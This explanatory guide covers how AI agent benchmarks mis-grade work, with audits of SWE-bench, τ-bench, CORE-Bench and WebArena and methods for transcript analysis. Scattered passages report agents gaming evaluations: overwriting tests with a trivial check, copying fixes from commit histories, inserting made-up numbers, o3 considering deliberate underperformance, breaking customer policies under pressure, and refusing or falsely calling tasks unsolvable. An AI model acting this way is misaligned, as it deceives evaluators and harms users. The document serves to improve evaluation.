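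To estimate how common overly strict tests are, Aggarwal and Hu had two model judges read each task's description and tests and decide whether a competent developer could write a correct fix that failed the tests. They flagged a task only when both judges agreed that this was possible. On tasks whose status was already known, this method caught 89% of the overly strict ones and wrongly flagged 4% of the sound ones. It flagged 23% of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a subset that experts had screened for such faults, and 35% of the 731 public tasks in the newer SWE-bench Pro.

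The 30 leading agents on Verified solved 31% of the flagged tasks on average and 88% of the unflagged ones. To check whether the judges had simply flagged hard tasks, Aggarwal and Hu had a model loosen the flagged tests and regraded 2,186 patches (code changes) that had failed only fail-to-pass tests. With the looser tests, 61% passed. Loosening any test lets more patches pass, and when they required the model to loosen tests that neither judge had flagged, 29% of the failed patches passed, most of them from five tasks.

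If all the newly passing patches were correct, each of the 30 agents would gain between 33 and 60 tasks out of 500. These gains are upper limits, because a patch may be wrong in the part that the loosened test no longer covers.

Some tests depend on a name, file path or exact message that the task's description omits. *What the Specification Did Not Say* (Ding, 2026) found such tests in a third or more of the tasks in benchmarks whose descriptions were release notes or summaries by a model, but in almost none where the benchmark's creators had screened the tasks or written them to fit the tests. On one benchmark, parts of the work that needed an unstated name or path failed in 80.6% of runs, compared with 48.4% for similar parts that did not.

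If a test checks for a detail that the task doesn't specify, such as a file's path, an evaluator can either loosen the test or add the detail to the task. Adding it is better when the detail matters, for example because another program will look for the file at that path.

### Tests that are too weak

In another Django task, the agent's code has to send a database password to a program through an environment variable, which can only hold text. The developers' fix converts the password to text first, but the only password in the original test was "secret", which is already text. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) found 25 patches that passed without the conversion. These patches would fail for anyone whose settings gave the password as a number.

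Yu and colleagues looked for such gaps in two steps. First, a model wrote tests for lines of code relevant to the fix that the existing tests never reached. Then a model wrote plausible but wrong patches that passed the original tests, and added a test for any patch that the expanded tests still missed. Trying to write a wrong answer that passes is a useful way to test any check.

Stronger tests rejected 2,184 of 11,041 patches, or about one in five, from the 30 leading agents on SWE-bench Verified. All of these patches had passed the original tests. The top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, and the agent dropped from first place to fifth.

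New tests can also be too strict. Yu and colleagues tried to prevent this by having models remove requirements specific to the developers' fix and relax any test that rejected an equivalent patch. Since models also decided which patches were equivalent, some of the 2,184 patches may still be correct.

On the same benchmark, correcting for strict tests would raise the leading agents' scores by up to 12 points, and correcting for weak ones lowered them by 14.6 points on average. These figures can't simply be added, because the studies used different methods and may not have covered the same 30 agents. But they suggest that false passes and false fails may largely cancel out in the totals. In both studies, the corrections changed nearly every agent's rank. A project's maintainers might still reject code that passes good tests.

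### OpenAI's audits of SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro

OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in August 2024 to get rid of these faults. Three engineers reviewed each of 1,699 SWE-bench tasks, and OpenAI kept 500. On February 23, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and advised other developers to stop too.

One reason was faulty tests. OpenAI had audited the 138 tasks that its model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 runs, with at least six engineers reviewing each task. It found serious faults in 59.4%. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests enforced implementation details that the description didn't state. In 18.8%, they checked for functions that the description didn't ask for, and the remaining 5.1% had other problems. The rate across the whole benchmark is probably lower, because OpenAI picked tasks that a model often failed. Even so,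 the 82 faulty tasks it found make up 16% of the benchmark.

The other reason was contamination, meaning that the answers were in the models' training data. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could each reproduce the developers' fix or the text of the task for some problems. Contamination makes strict tests more misleading, because a model trained on the fix can supply a detail missing from the task description. One Django task requires a parameter named `edit_only`, which the description doesn't explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that Django had added this parameter around version 4.1.

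OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. The next day, a post on the forum LessWrong, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, urged people not to switch. Its author had used Claude to audit 100 random tasks and found many tests that barely checked the required feature. One task was to let users register with an invitation and no email address, but both tests supplied an email address. In another task, the test wrongly required the operator "is not one of" to return false for a value that wasn't in the list, because the benchmark had copied the test from a time when the operator had a bug.

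In July 2026 OpenAI reached a similar conclusion. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports an audit of all 731 public tasks. An automated filter read the instructions, the tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks for review. Two reviews of those 286 followed:

- Investigator agents examined each task several times. They could run the tests and study the surrounding code, which helped them separate details that a careful reader could infer from details that nobody could. A researcher then made the final decision. This review judged 200 tasks broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark.
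- Five experienced software engineers reviewed each task. They formed a view from the description, the tests and the reference solution before they saw the filter's analysis. They judged 249 tasks broken, or 34.1%.

OpenAI put the figure at about 30% and withdrew its recommendation. It sorted the faults into four main types, shown here with invented examples for the `can_return` function:

| Fault | Meaning | Example |
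|---|---|---|
| Overly strict test | Enforces a detail of the implementation that the task leaves open | The test requires a helper function named `days_left` |
| Underspecified prompt | Omits a requirement that the tests enforce and that nobody could reasonably infer | The test expects the function to refuse all gift cards |
| Low-coverage test | Checks too little of the requested feature | No test tries day 31 |
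| Misleading prompt | Points to the wrong behaviour or contradicts the tests | The prompt says 30 days and the test expects 28 |

In a task from the OpenLibrary project, the description specified one space but the hidden test required two, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

The two reviews differed most on low-coverage tests. The engineers chose this as the most common fault for 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, and the agents for 4.1%. Both figures may be too low. Nobody reviewed the 445 tasks that the filter had passed, and the filter relied partly on records of failed attempts, which are more likely to reveal a strict test than a weak one. Yu and colleagues were able to strengthen the tests for half the tasks in Verified, and about as often when they tried their method on 150 Pro tasks. Their standard is looser, though, because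 one plausible wrong patch is enough to show that a test could be stronger.

Models' scores on the public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks had been impossible, no model could have scored above 70%, so models must have been passing some of the broken ones. A model could pass a broken task if the tests were weak, or if it remembered or guessed the missing details. Some models also found the answers during the trial. The Decoder reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis had dropped the benchmark in mid-June because models were copying solutions from the projects' commit histories.

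Ganhotra (2026) complains in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* that OpenAI did not publish its verdicts on individual tasks. Other developers therefore can't use those verdicts to exclude the broken tasks and recalculate their scores.

### The Agentic Benchmark Checklist

A year before the Pro audit, Zhu and colleagues drew on 17 widely used agent benchmarks to write a checklist for faults like these. The checklist centers on two conditions. A task has *task validity* when an agent can complete it if and only if the agent has the ability the task is meant to measure. A check has *outcome validity* when it passes an agent if and only if the agent completed the task. When they applied the checklist to ten benchmarks, seven violated task validity and seven violated outcome validity.

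The best-known example from Zhu and colleagues is τ-bench. In 38% of its airline tasks, the customer asks for something impossible, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket, and the agent passes if it leaves the database unchanged. Zhu and colleagues tested an agent that returned only empty responses. It passed all of these tasks, scoring 38%, while an agent built on GPT-4o scored 35%. Only 6% of the retail tasks had this flaw.

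As in the late kettle task, the state check gave the same grade to a correct refusal and a crash, so an agent could pass the task without knowing anything about airline tickets.

SWE-Lancer, which uses real freelance programming jobs, stored its tests in a password-protected archive on the agent's file system. An agent could not read the tests without the password, but it could overwrite them with a test that only checks that 1 equals 1, and score 100% without doing any of the jobs. Copying the tests in only after the agent has stopped would prevent this.

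The team also used the checklist to repair CVE-Bench, in which agents attack vulnerable websites. In one type of attack, the agent tells the database to pause if a guess about its contents is true, and learns the answer from the delay. The benchmark checked for this attack by looking for the pause command, `SLEEP`, in the database's log. An agent could pass by putting the command anywhere in its query, even where the database would never execute it. This flaw overstated performance by 32.5%.

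Zhu and colleagues found a second fault in CVE-Bench because agents succeeded at one attack so consistently in trial runs that the results looked too good. The attack was supposed to trick the website into contacting a forbidden server, but agents could contact the server themselves over a shared network. The researchers recommend investigating odd patterns, such as an agent that fails easy tasks or succeeds only on hard ones. Anthropic similarly advises that if a leading model never succeeds in many trials of a task, the task is probably broken.

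### Counting a completion only if the agent respected every policy

A state check can also be too weak because it doesn't cover rules about how the agent should work. *ST-WebAgentBench* (Levy, Wiesel and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this matters for web agents. It has 375 tasks in three business applications, and each task comes with policies. For example, an agent may have to ask the user before deleting a customer record, or keep new code repositories private even when the user asks for a public one.

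Their main score, Completion under Policy (CuP), is

CuP = (1/T) × Σ Cₜ × 1[Vₜ = 0]

where T is the number of tasks, Cₜ is 1 if the agent completed task t and 0 otherwise, and Vₜ is the number of policy violations in that task. The last term is 1 if there were no violations and 0 if there were any. An agent that does nothing breaks no policy in most cases but still scores 0, because it completed nothing.

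Three open agents completed 24.3% of tasks on average, but their average CuP was 15.0%, so about 38% of the completed tasks involved at least one violation. CuP was 18.2% on tasks with one active policy and 7.1% on tasks with five or more. Tasks with many policies may also be harder in other ways, but some decline is expected because there are more policies to break. An agent that keeps each of five policies 90% of the time, independently, keeps all five only 59% of the time (0.9⁵).

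The same arithmetic applies to errors in the checks. If each of five policy checks wrongly reports a violation in 2% of clean trials, and these errors are independent, almost 10% of clean trials will fail (1 − 0.98⁵). An error rate that is acceptable for a single check may therefore be too high when a trial must pass several.

Many violations, such as deleting a customer record without asking, don't show in the final state, so the policy checks also have to cover the agent's actions.

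### Checks to run before use

An evaluator can find many of these faults by grading a few staged trials before testing any agent. For the kettle tasks, they could be:

| Staged trial | Delivered 12 days ago | Delivered 47 days ago | Required verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference solution | Verifies identity, refunds $64, explains | Verifies identity, refuses, explains the 30-day limit | Pass |
| Agent that does nothing | No messages, no refund | No messages, no refund | Fail |
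| Different valid solution | Reads the returns policy before verifying identity, then refunds $64 | Reads the returns policy first, then refuses and explains in other words | Pass |
| Plausible wrong solution | Gives $64 in store credit | Refuses the refund but gives store credit as a favour | Fail |

**The reference solution must pass.** A pass shows that the task is possible and that its graders work together. The solution should pass repeatedly, on the same machines and under the same limits as the agents. According to its *SWE-bench Verified* page, Epoch AI leaves out 16 of the 500 tasks because they don't run reliably on its systems, for instance because a test needs internet access. In Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026), changing only the computing resources moved agents' scores by more than the few points that often separate the top models.

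**An agent that does nothing must fail.** This applies to the combined verdict of all the graders, because the state check alone passes an idle agent in the second kettle task. The check on identity verification will also pass it if that check only tests whether the agent opened an order too early, since an idle agent never opens one.

Some benchmarks apply these two requirements to every test. In ProgramBench, where agents rebuild a program without seeing its code, each test had to pass on the real program and fail on a dummy one, according to Vetto's *ProgramBench Vetted*. In *SWEeper-Bench* (2026), agents look for bugs in web applications, and the grader is also an agent, which tries out the application in a browser. The paper reports that over three runs of 200 tasks, the test for the bug passed 0.2% of the time on the faulty versions and 99.8% on the repaired ones. The test that other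 features still worked passed about 99% of the time on both.

A test must accept valid solutions that differ from the reference solution. Running the reference solution can't reveal that a test is too strict, because whoever wrote the test probably had that solution in mind. For example, the Django fix that returns "0-0-0" passes its own test. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), another coding benchmark, ran a strict check with reference solutions, but 22.7% of its task descriptions were still rewritten in a later review.

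An evaluator can get an independent solution by asking a colleague to do the task from its description, without seeing the tests or the reference solution. If the colleague's solution fails, someone has to work out whether the colleague made a mistake, the description left something out, or the test is too strict. Old trials are another source of solutions. When Aggarwal and Hu loosened a test, they required the unfixed code to still fail it and the reference solution to pass, along with the patches from other agents that had passed before.

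**A plausible wrong solution must fail.** Aggarwal and Hu did not include this among their three conditions, but they give an example of a test that a wrong answer could pass. One of their loosened tests accepted any absolute file path containing the program name `pylint`, so it would have accepted the wrong path `/tmp/pylint` as well as the correct one.

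## Comparing answers with reference answers

Some tasks end in an answer, such as a revenue figure, the name of a park or a list of monthly totals. These tasks produce no code to run and often don't change a database, so the grader compares the agent's answer with a *reference answer*, a correct answer stored with the task. A strict comparison passes only answers that match the reference character for character, which tends to cause false fails. A loose comparison also passes answers that express the same meaning in different words, but it tends to cause false passes.

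### One question, five comparisons

Suppose the manager of the kettle shop asks an agent how much the shop refunded on kettles in March, to the nearest dollar or better. The reference answer is $1,284.60. An evaluator could compare answers in five ways, roughly from strictest to loosest:

- *Exact match*: the answer must be "$1,284.60", character for character.
- *Normalised match*: a program puts both answers into a standard form, here by removing dollar signs, the word "dollars", commas and final zeros. The results must then be identical.
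- *Numeric tolerance*: a program reads the whole answer as one amount and accepts anything within 50 cents of the reference.
- *Substring match*: a program normalises the answer and looks for the reference amount anywhere in it.
- *Judge equivalence*: a model reads the question and both answers and decides whether they mean the same thing.

| Agent's answer | In fact | Exact | Normalised | Tolerance | Substring | Judge |
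|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,284.60 | Right | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| 1284.6 dollars | Right | Fail | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| $1,285 | Right | Fail | Fail | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| The shop refunded $1,284.60 on kettles. | Right | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Not $1,284.60, which includes toasters, but $1,102.40 | Wrong | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| $1,102.40, $1,284.60 or $1,310.00 | Wrong | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass | Fail |
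| $900.20 online and $348.40 in the shop | Wrong | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The judge column shows what a careful judge would return, but a real judge may make mistakes. In the last row, for instance, the judge has to add the two amounts and detect that $1,248.60 is not $1,284.60.

Small changes to the programs would change these verdicts. If the tolerance check took the first number in the text, it would accept the full sentence, but also the answer that begins "Not $1,284.60". With a 5% tolerance, it would accept $1,248.60. A normaliser that deleted every currency sign would accept €1,284.60, so it should convert or compare units, never discard them.

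### Stating the format in the task

An evaluator can make a strict comparison fairer by telling the agent what form the answer should take. *WebChoreArena* (2025), a set of tedious browser tasks, includes instructions such as "Provide only the answer without any additional words" in tasks graded by exact matching. Zhu and colleagues count ignoring a stated format as a real failure by the agent.

Marking an answer wrong for its format is fair if another program has to read the output, but the score then combines the ability to solve the problem with the ability to follow the format. On *BixBench3* (2026), a test of computational biology, Claude Opus 5 came seventh, largely because it broke the output format on three tasks. In one, it gave columns names like "Col-0" where the task required names like "col0_tpm", and the grader treated the columns as missing. With those three tasks left out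 for every model, Opus 5 came second, scoring 0.455 to GPT 5.6 Sol's 0.458. A developer choosing a model for biology would want to know both results.

Normalisation can remove differences that don't matter. The grading programs in *TimeWarp* (2026), a benchmark for web agents, ignore capital letters, accents, extra spaces and punctuation at either end of an answer. They also convert answers such as "thirteen" and "57.7 million" to numbers, which must match exactly unless the task sets a tolerance.

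### CORE-Bench and the width of a tolerance

Some of the scientific results that agents must reproduce for CORE-Bench vary from run to run, so the benchmark's creators ran each paper's code three times and accepted any number inside a 95% prediction interval, the range that should contain a further run 95% of the time. The interval is

mean ± t × s × √(1 + 1/n)

where n is the number of runs, s is their standard deviation and t is a multiplier that depends on n. For three runs t is 4.30, so the interval extends about 4.97 standard deviations either side of the mean. If the runs gave 96.1, 96.2 and 96.3, s would be 0.1 and the grader would accept anything from 95.70 to 96.70. If all three gave 96.124991, s would be 0 and the interval would shrink to a single point.

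*CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* (Kapoor, 2025) reports that on tasks with fully deterministic results, the grader rejected answers over tiny differences in the last decimal places. The same strictness is probably why an answer of 96.12 failed against a reference answer of 96.124991.

Kapoor also explains why Claude Opus 4.5's score rose from 42% to 95%. Replacing the benchmark's standard wrapper with Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding agent, raised it to 78%. Kapoor's team then raised it to 95% by checking answers by hand, marking eight rejected ones as correct, and removing one task whose dataset had disappeared from the web. These grading and task faults had mattered less when the benchmark was new, because the best agents scored only about 20% and rarely got far enough to give a correct answer in an unexpected form.

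In *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) later examined transcripts from the benchmark and found errors in 15 of its 45 tasks. Seven had grading errors, four were impossible, three had unclear questions and one had a wrong reference answer. The team changed the grader to accept differences within the default tolerance of a standard numerical library, unrounded results where the reference was rounded, and the logical value True where the reference was the text "True".

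As described, these changes would not make 96.12 pass, because it differs from 96.124991 by about 0.005 and the default tolerance for a number that size is about 0.001. Nadgir and colleagues still count two failures in their later runs as precision or rounding errors by the agent. Whether rounding is an error depends on how many decimal places the user needs, so the task should specify how many.

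The same review found 20 tasks in which an agent could get the right answer without reproducing the paper. One task was to give the label of the blue line in a plot, which an agent could guess from the plotting software's colour order. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) reports similar problems in the benchmark's easier versions, where the answer was often visible in the plotting code or came from a small set of labels or colours. Comparing answers can't catch these shortcuts, because the answers are right. Asking for a measured value instead of a colour makes guessing harder, but finding an answer that the agent copied from an old results file requires reading the transcript.

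### WebArena's errors in both directions

WebArena relies heavily on substring matching. *Surfer 2* (2025), which describes a computer-use agent, counts 176 tasks whose answer must include a given string and 45 that need an exact match. Zhu and colleagues note that the substring checks ignore the rest of the answer, so an agent can pass by listing every candidate. In their introduction, they say this overstates agents' performance by 5.2%. In their detailed findings, they give a range of 1.4–5.2% and attribute part of the overestimate to the benchmark's model judge.

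They also tested an agent that output all the data it could reach on τ-bench, which checks some answers by searching for substrings. It passed 40% of the airline tasks and 9.6% of the retail tasks. Most of those passes came from the flaw that lets an agent pass by doing nothing, so outputting the data added 2 percentage points on the airline tasks and 3.6 on the retail tasks.

To keep substring matching usable, *TimeWarp* matches whole words, so that "10" is not found inside "100", and lets a task name strings that the answer must not contain. In the kettle example, the evaluator could exclude $1,102.40 and $1,310.00, which would reject both the list and the negated answer. But this would also reject the correct answer "$1,284.60, not $1,102.40". Putting the final amount in a separate field avoids this problem.

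WebArena also rejects many correct results. In *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite*, Gan, He and colleagues (2026) reviewed the failed trials of a GPT-5.5 agent in four set-ups on a 165-task version of the benchmark. They changed a failure to a success only if the recorded evidence showed that the agent had met the task's requirements. This raised the success rate by 5.45 to 8.49 percentage points, with the largest increase from 26.06% to 34.55%. Common causes of the incorrect failures were strict answer formats, changes to a site that the final check missed, and a correct result followed by an incompatible final action.

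Gan and colleagues reviewed only failures, so their corrections could only raise the score. Their result is therefore compatible with the overestimate Zhu and colleagues found, and a given agent's net score could be too high or too low. The developers of the web agent *cotomi Act* (2026) found errors in both directions and had three annotators check every automatic verdict on 179 WebArena tasks.

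### Asking a judge whether two answers match

To compare answers, the judge receives the question, the reference answer and the agent's answer. This is much easier than deciding from a transcript whether an agent succeeded, because the judge already has the right answer. The prompt should still specify how to treat rounding, extra information, several candidate answers and missing units, or the judge will apply its own rules.

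Zhu and colleagues describe a WebArena task in which a model judge accepted a wrong answer. The task asked how long it would take to walk from MIT to Harvard and then drive to Boston's Logan airport, and the reference answer was 63 minutes. The agent answered that the walk takes 45 minutes and the drive 8, which adds up to 53. One case can't show how often judges make such mistakes, and a newer model might well have added correctly. It is still safer to ask the agent for a single total and have a program compare it with the reference.

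The judge also accepted an empty reply when the reference answer was "N/A", which marks a request that the agent can't fulfil, so an agent that did nothing could pass those tasks.

Developers have changed WebArena's matching in opposite ways. *Surfer 2* replaced the string checks with five GPT-4.1 judges and took the majority verdict. *WebArena Verified*, a corrected release of the benchmark from the software company ServiceNow, removed its model judge.

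### What WebArena Verified changed

For *WebArena Verified*, El Hattami, Thakkar and colleagues (2025) audited all 812 WebArena tasks, clarified ambiguous instructions and replaced substring matching with comparisons that depend on the type of data. The agent must return a structured record with fields for the kind of work it did, whether it succeeded, and any data it retrieved.

ServiceNow's *Welcome to WebArena-Verified* gives the example of an agent asked for the number of successful orders in each month from January to May 2023. The agent returns "Jan" with 12, "Feb" with 7, "March" with 5, and so on. The grading program converts the months to "january", "february" and "march" and the counts to numbers, then compares each field with the reference answer.

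With this design, an agent that lists every candidate fails because its list has entries that the reference lacks. An agent also can't put "not $1,284.60" in a field that takes only a number. Specific codes, such as one for "not found", replace "N/A", so an empty reply no longer passes. The record also shows when an agent that was asked to retrieve data only opened the right page, an error that the original check could miss.

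El Hattami and colleagues found that the new version reduced false fails by about 11%. This supports the stricter design, since one might expect stricter comparisons to reject more correct answers. But they tested only one baseline agent, and the result does not measure how many false passes the changes removed.

Removing the judge also meant changing some of the questions. One originally asked for the main criticisms of a product, with the relevant sentences. In the new version, according to ServiceNow's *Removing LLM-Based Evaluation*, the agent must list the titles of all reviews with two stars or fewer. A program can check those titles exactly, but the agent no longer has to recognise a criticism and can ignore complaints in a three-star review. If the agent's real job is to summarise reviews, the original question may be the better test, even with an imperfect judge. A later section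 covers rubrics for judging such answers, including long reports.

### Questions that are hard to answer and easy to check

Browsing benchmarks need questions that take real research but have answers short enough to compare. Anthropic describes the questions in BrowseComp, one such benchmark, as easy to verify but hard to solve.

A writer can create such a question by starting with the answer. Suppose the writer picks an obscure cookbook from the 1970s and collects facts about it from different web pages: its author had taught chemistry, its publisher closed within five years, and a later edition dropped the chapter on pressure cookers. The question gives these facts and asks for the title. Each fact fits many books, so the agent has to find candidates and rule them out one by one. The grader only has to compare the agent's title with the correct one, allowing for a missing subtitle or a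 different spelling. A random guess would almost never be right, unlike a guess at the colour of a line.

However, the answer is easy to check only against the reference. The question's writer knows that the chosen book fits the facts, but showing that no other book fits could take as much research as answering the question. If an agent finds another book that fits, the grader will mark its answer wrong. An evaluator can look for such cases by opening the agent's sources whenever its answer differs from the reference, which takes minutes if the agent cites a page for each fact.

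These questions also leave out much of what a research agent does. Finding one title does not show that the agent can weigh conflicting sources or write a report that covers what the reader needs.

### Wrong, outdated and incomplete references

Even a perfect comparison gives the wrong grade if the reference is wrong. In one CORE-Bench task, the question asked for the highest value on a plot's vertical axis and the stored answer was the lowest. On BIRD, where models turn questions into database queries, Zhu and colleagues cite corrections that found 11.65% of the reference queries to be wrong. They estimate a model's true success rate p from its measured rate p₀ and the share e of wrong references:

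p = (1 − e) × p₀ + e × (1 − p₀)

For the leading system, a measured 74.9% becomes 69.1%. Allowing for sampling error, that system's true rank could be anywhere from first to thirteenth.

The formula assumes that every grade on a task with a wrong reference answer is itself wrong, so it counts passes as failures and failures as passes. Counting failures as passes is much too generous to weak models. The formula raises one model's score from 6.3% to 16.5%, although a model that weak probably got most of those tasks wrong by any standard. Correcting the reference answers and grading again takes more work but doesn't require these assumptions.

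A correct reference answer can also become wrong later. *Web$hell* (2026) used the browsing benchmark WebWalkerQA but excluded questions whose source pages had become inaccessible or no longer contained the evidence for the stored answer, leaving 420. Evaluators can prevent this by saving copies of the pages, or by putting a date in the question ("as of March 31, 2026") if the old information stays available. Software changes can also make a reference answer wrong. On one CORE-Bench task, Python 3.12 and newer libraries gave a different answer from Python 3.6, which the paper being reproduced had used.

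Many questions have several right answers. One BIRD question asks for details of the country with the smallest population. If two countries tie, one valid query returns both and another returns only one. Nadgir and colleagues changed their grader to accept more than one answer to six questions. For one of these, the paper's code produced three different p-values that fitted the question. For another, two plots showed the same line in different colours. Accepting both colours is fair, but it makes guessing easier. If the plots use five colours, a blind guess succeeds 40% of the time instead of 20%. Rewriting the question to name the plot would leave only one right answer.

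Agents' failures can help evaluators find bad references. During the construction of one CORE-Bench task, three runs of the code gave the same answer. Several agents later failed the task without any visible mistake, and when Nadgir and colleagues ran the code twice more, they found that the answer varied. Checking only failures will miss references that let wrong answers pass, so the evaluator should also check a sample of passes.

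## Analysing transcripts

A transcript can expose copied answers. It can also show whether the agent or its environment caused a failure, and whether the agent did any harm during the task.

### What the outcome leaves out

*Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, a comparison of nine models on nine benchmarks, has examples of all of these. Agents working on AssistantBench, a set of web research questions, sometimes came across the benchmark's dataset online, including the answers. After failing to run a paper's code for CORE-Bench, DeepSeek V3 inserted made-up numbers into the file. Another agent couldn't run a paper's simulations, so it guessed which scheduling method would use the most energy, and a guess like that will sometimes be right.

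On the airline tasks, an agent charged $2,010 to a customer whose budget was $1,000, and used the wrong payment method. A pass-or-fail score gives that trial the same zero as one in which the agent booked nothing. In other trials, the browser crashed or a search tool blocked further requests, so a failure was weak evidence about the agent.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, read hundreds of transcripts and compared what they found with published reports from safety organisations. They sorted the problems by the conclusion that each one undermines:

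| Conclusion drawn from a score | What can undermine it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The agent has this much ability | Score too high: looked-up answers, shortcuts, tampering with the grader | Coding agents found the later fix in a project's version history |
| The agent has no more ability than this | Score too low: missing tools, grading errors, refusals, deliberate underperformance | Installing missing Python packages raised results on a cybersecurity test by 10% |
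| The ability will carry over to real work | Limits of the wrapper, tight budgets, one recurring obstacle, partial progress that earns no credit, poor quality in work that passes | Maintainers would reject about half of the SWE-bench solutions that pass the tests |
| The agent is safe to deploy | Costly actions, broken rules, dangerous reasoning | OpenAI's o3 considered underperforming on a test before it answered honestly |

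### Code, a model and a person

Code can count the turns, tokens and tool calls in every transcript, and search for error messages such as "command not found". Anthropic tracks most of these counts over time, along with response times, rather than making them conditions for passing. A sudden rise in turns per task is worth investigating even if the success rate hasn't changed.

A model can search transcripts for behaviour that has no fixed wording, such as giving up and asking the user for help, while a person reading them can notice things that nobody thought to search for.

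The UK AI Security Institute used grading by code, by models and by people in *Assuring Agent Safety Evaluations By Analysing Transcripts* (2025). Nine unnamed models each made ten attempts at each of 71 cybersecurity tasks in which the agent must find a hidden string, producing 6,390 transcripts, many of them longer than 10,000 words.

Staff began by reading a sample of failed transcripts from ten tasks. They noticed that some models refused outright, while others tried and then gave up, and they used this distinction to decide what to count.

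About 30% of one model's transcripts ran to some 800 messages, although successful attempts tended to take fewer than 100. In those long transcripts, 95% of the model's messages were versions of "I'm sorry, but I can't comply with that". The model usually submitted these messages as answers, and it called the submission tool 60,000 times in 710 attempts. These refusals counted as failures in the success rate, which therefore couldn't show whether the model could solve those tasks.

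Gradual resignation was harder to count because each model worded it differently. The Institute had GPT-4.1 check each message separately for a given statement, such as a claim that the task couldn't be solved with the information provided. On ten tasks the agents had failed, three models made such statements in 20–60% of their messages. The two newest models almost never did.

Searching 90 failed transcripts for one statement cost about £30. At that rate, searching all 6,390 would have cost about £2,100 per statement, or somewhat less because failed attempts are usually the longest. The Institute only spot-checked GPT-4.1's labels, so the percentages are rough. It also did not rerun the tasks with the refusals fixed, which would have shown how many more the models could solve.

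### Seven steps, applied to failed trials

*Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) sets out a sequence of steps for this kind of study. Kirgis and colleagues studied 13 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, on the airline tasks of τ-bench. Their work shows how the steps apply to the common question of whether failed trials were the agent's fault.

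1. **Define the purpose.** Here it is to find out whether scores understate what agents can do. Kirgis and colleagues' first principle is to choose such a target at the start, because it determines which mistakes matter. In a search for agents that deleted a database, a person can quickly dismiss a few false alarms, but a missed case is serious. An estimate of how many failures were unfair needs few errors of either kind.
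2. **Prepare the transcripts.** The evaluator collects them in a database with their scores and settings. Dubois and colleagues removed incomplete runs in their own example, but for this question those should stay, since a crash may be the environment's fault. Kirgis and colleagues' second principle is to confirm that nothing essential is missing. A reader can't assign blame without the policy, the customer's instructions, the tool results and the expected answer.
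3. **Explore.** Someone reads a varied sample, including trials that hit a limit, suspiciously quick successes, and easy tasks failed by models that solve hard ones. Kirgis and colleagues looked for tasks with a success rate below 5%, and for tasks that stronger models failed more often than weaker ones.
4. **Refine the question.** "Whose fault was it?" becomes a list of signs to look for. For the airline tasks there were three: errors in the database, an expected answer that conflicts with the policy, and unclear instructions to the simulated customer.
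5. **Develop a scanner.** A scanner is any automated method of finding a pattern in transcripts, whether a keyword search or a judge. Kirgis and colleagues gave two judges a decision procedure, described below.
6. **Validate it.** People label a sample without seeing the scanner's labels. The sample has to include transcripts that the scanner did not flag, or nobody will learn what it misses.
7. **Use the results.** The evaluator can repair tasks, rerun trials or compare how often the pattern occurs in different models.

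In step 5, the judge blames the benchmark only after ruling out the agent. The judge first confirms that the trial failed, then checks whether the agent clearly broke the written policy or ignored something central to the customer's request. If the agent did either, it is at fault. If not, the judge looks for a specific defect in the benchmark: an expected answer that contradicts the policy or the tool results, or a request with several reasonable readings. If the judge finds no such defect, the failure still counts against the agent. The judge must cite evidence from the transcript, which Dubois and colleagues also recommend because scanners sometimes report content that isn't there.

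Dubois and colleagues illustrate steps 5 and 6 with a scanner for refusals. A search for words such as "sorry" and "dangerous" missed many refusals, so they had a judge sort samples into four categories, from no refusal to persistent refusal. The judge's category matched the researcher's on 99.0% of 400 samples. When they reviewed the results, however, they found that the definitions did not cover cases where a model abandoned a task by claiming that it was unsolvable or that the environment was broken. Evaluators should therefore check such a claim before deciding whether the model was at fault.

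### Half the airline tasks were flawed

Kirgis and colleagues checked every airline task by hand after the judges had read the transcripts. They found faults in 25 of the 50: nine conflicts with the policy, eight ambiguous instructions, and eight database or grading errors. In one task, the tool for upgrading a cabin changed only the price. They then treated their own verdicts as correct and compared them with those of the two judges and of an earlier review by a team at Amazon.

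| Reviewer | Tasks flagged | Flags that were right | Flawed tasks found |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 35 | 66% | 92% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 33 | 73% | 96% |
| Amazon's team | 24 | 83% | 80% |

The judges worked well as a first filter, but anyone relying on GPT-5 alone would have thrown out 12 sound tasks. The share of flawed tasks that the judges found may also be somewhat overestimated, because the people who made the final decisions already had the judges' flags. Human reviewers can also disagree about what counts as a flaw. Amazon's team agreed with Kirgis and colleagues on 41 of the 50 tasks, a kappa of 0.64.

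Removing the flawed tasks raised the average pass^5, the probability that an agent succeeds in all five of its trials, from 20.8% to 40.0%. These averages imply that agents scored about 1.6% on the removed tasks, as one would expect if most were impossible to pass. But the search had concentrated on tasks that agents failed, and removing such tasks raises the average even when some are sound but hard. Repairing the tasks and rerunning them would give a better estimate of how much the flaws lowered the score.

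A second search found a weakness that the scores didn't show. In 13 of the 25 sound tasks, the simulated customer is told to press for something the policy forbids, and a judge looked for trials in which the agent gave in. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo had similar pass^5 scores, but GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely to be talked into breaking the policy. This difference matters to a company choosing between them, because real customers also press for exceptions.

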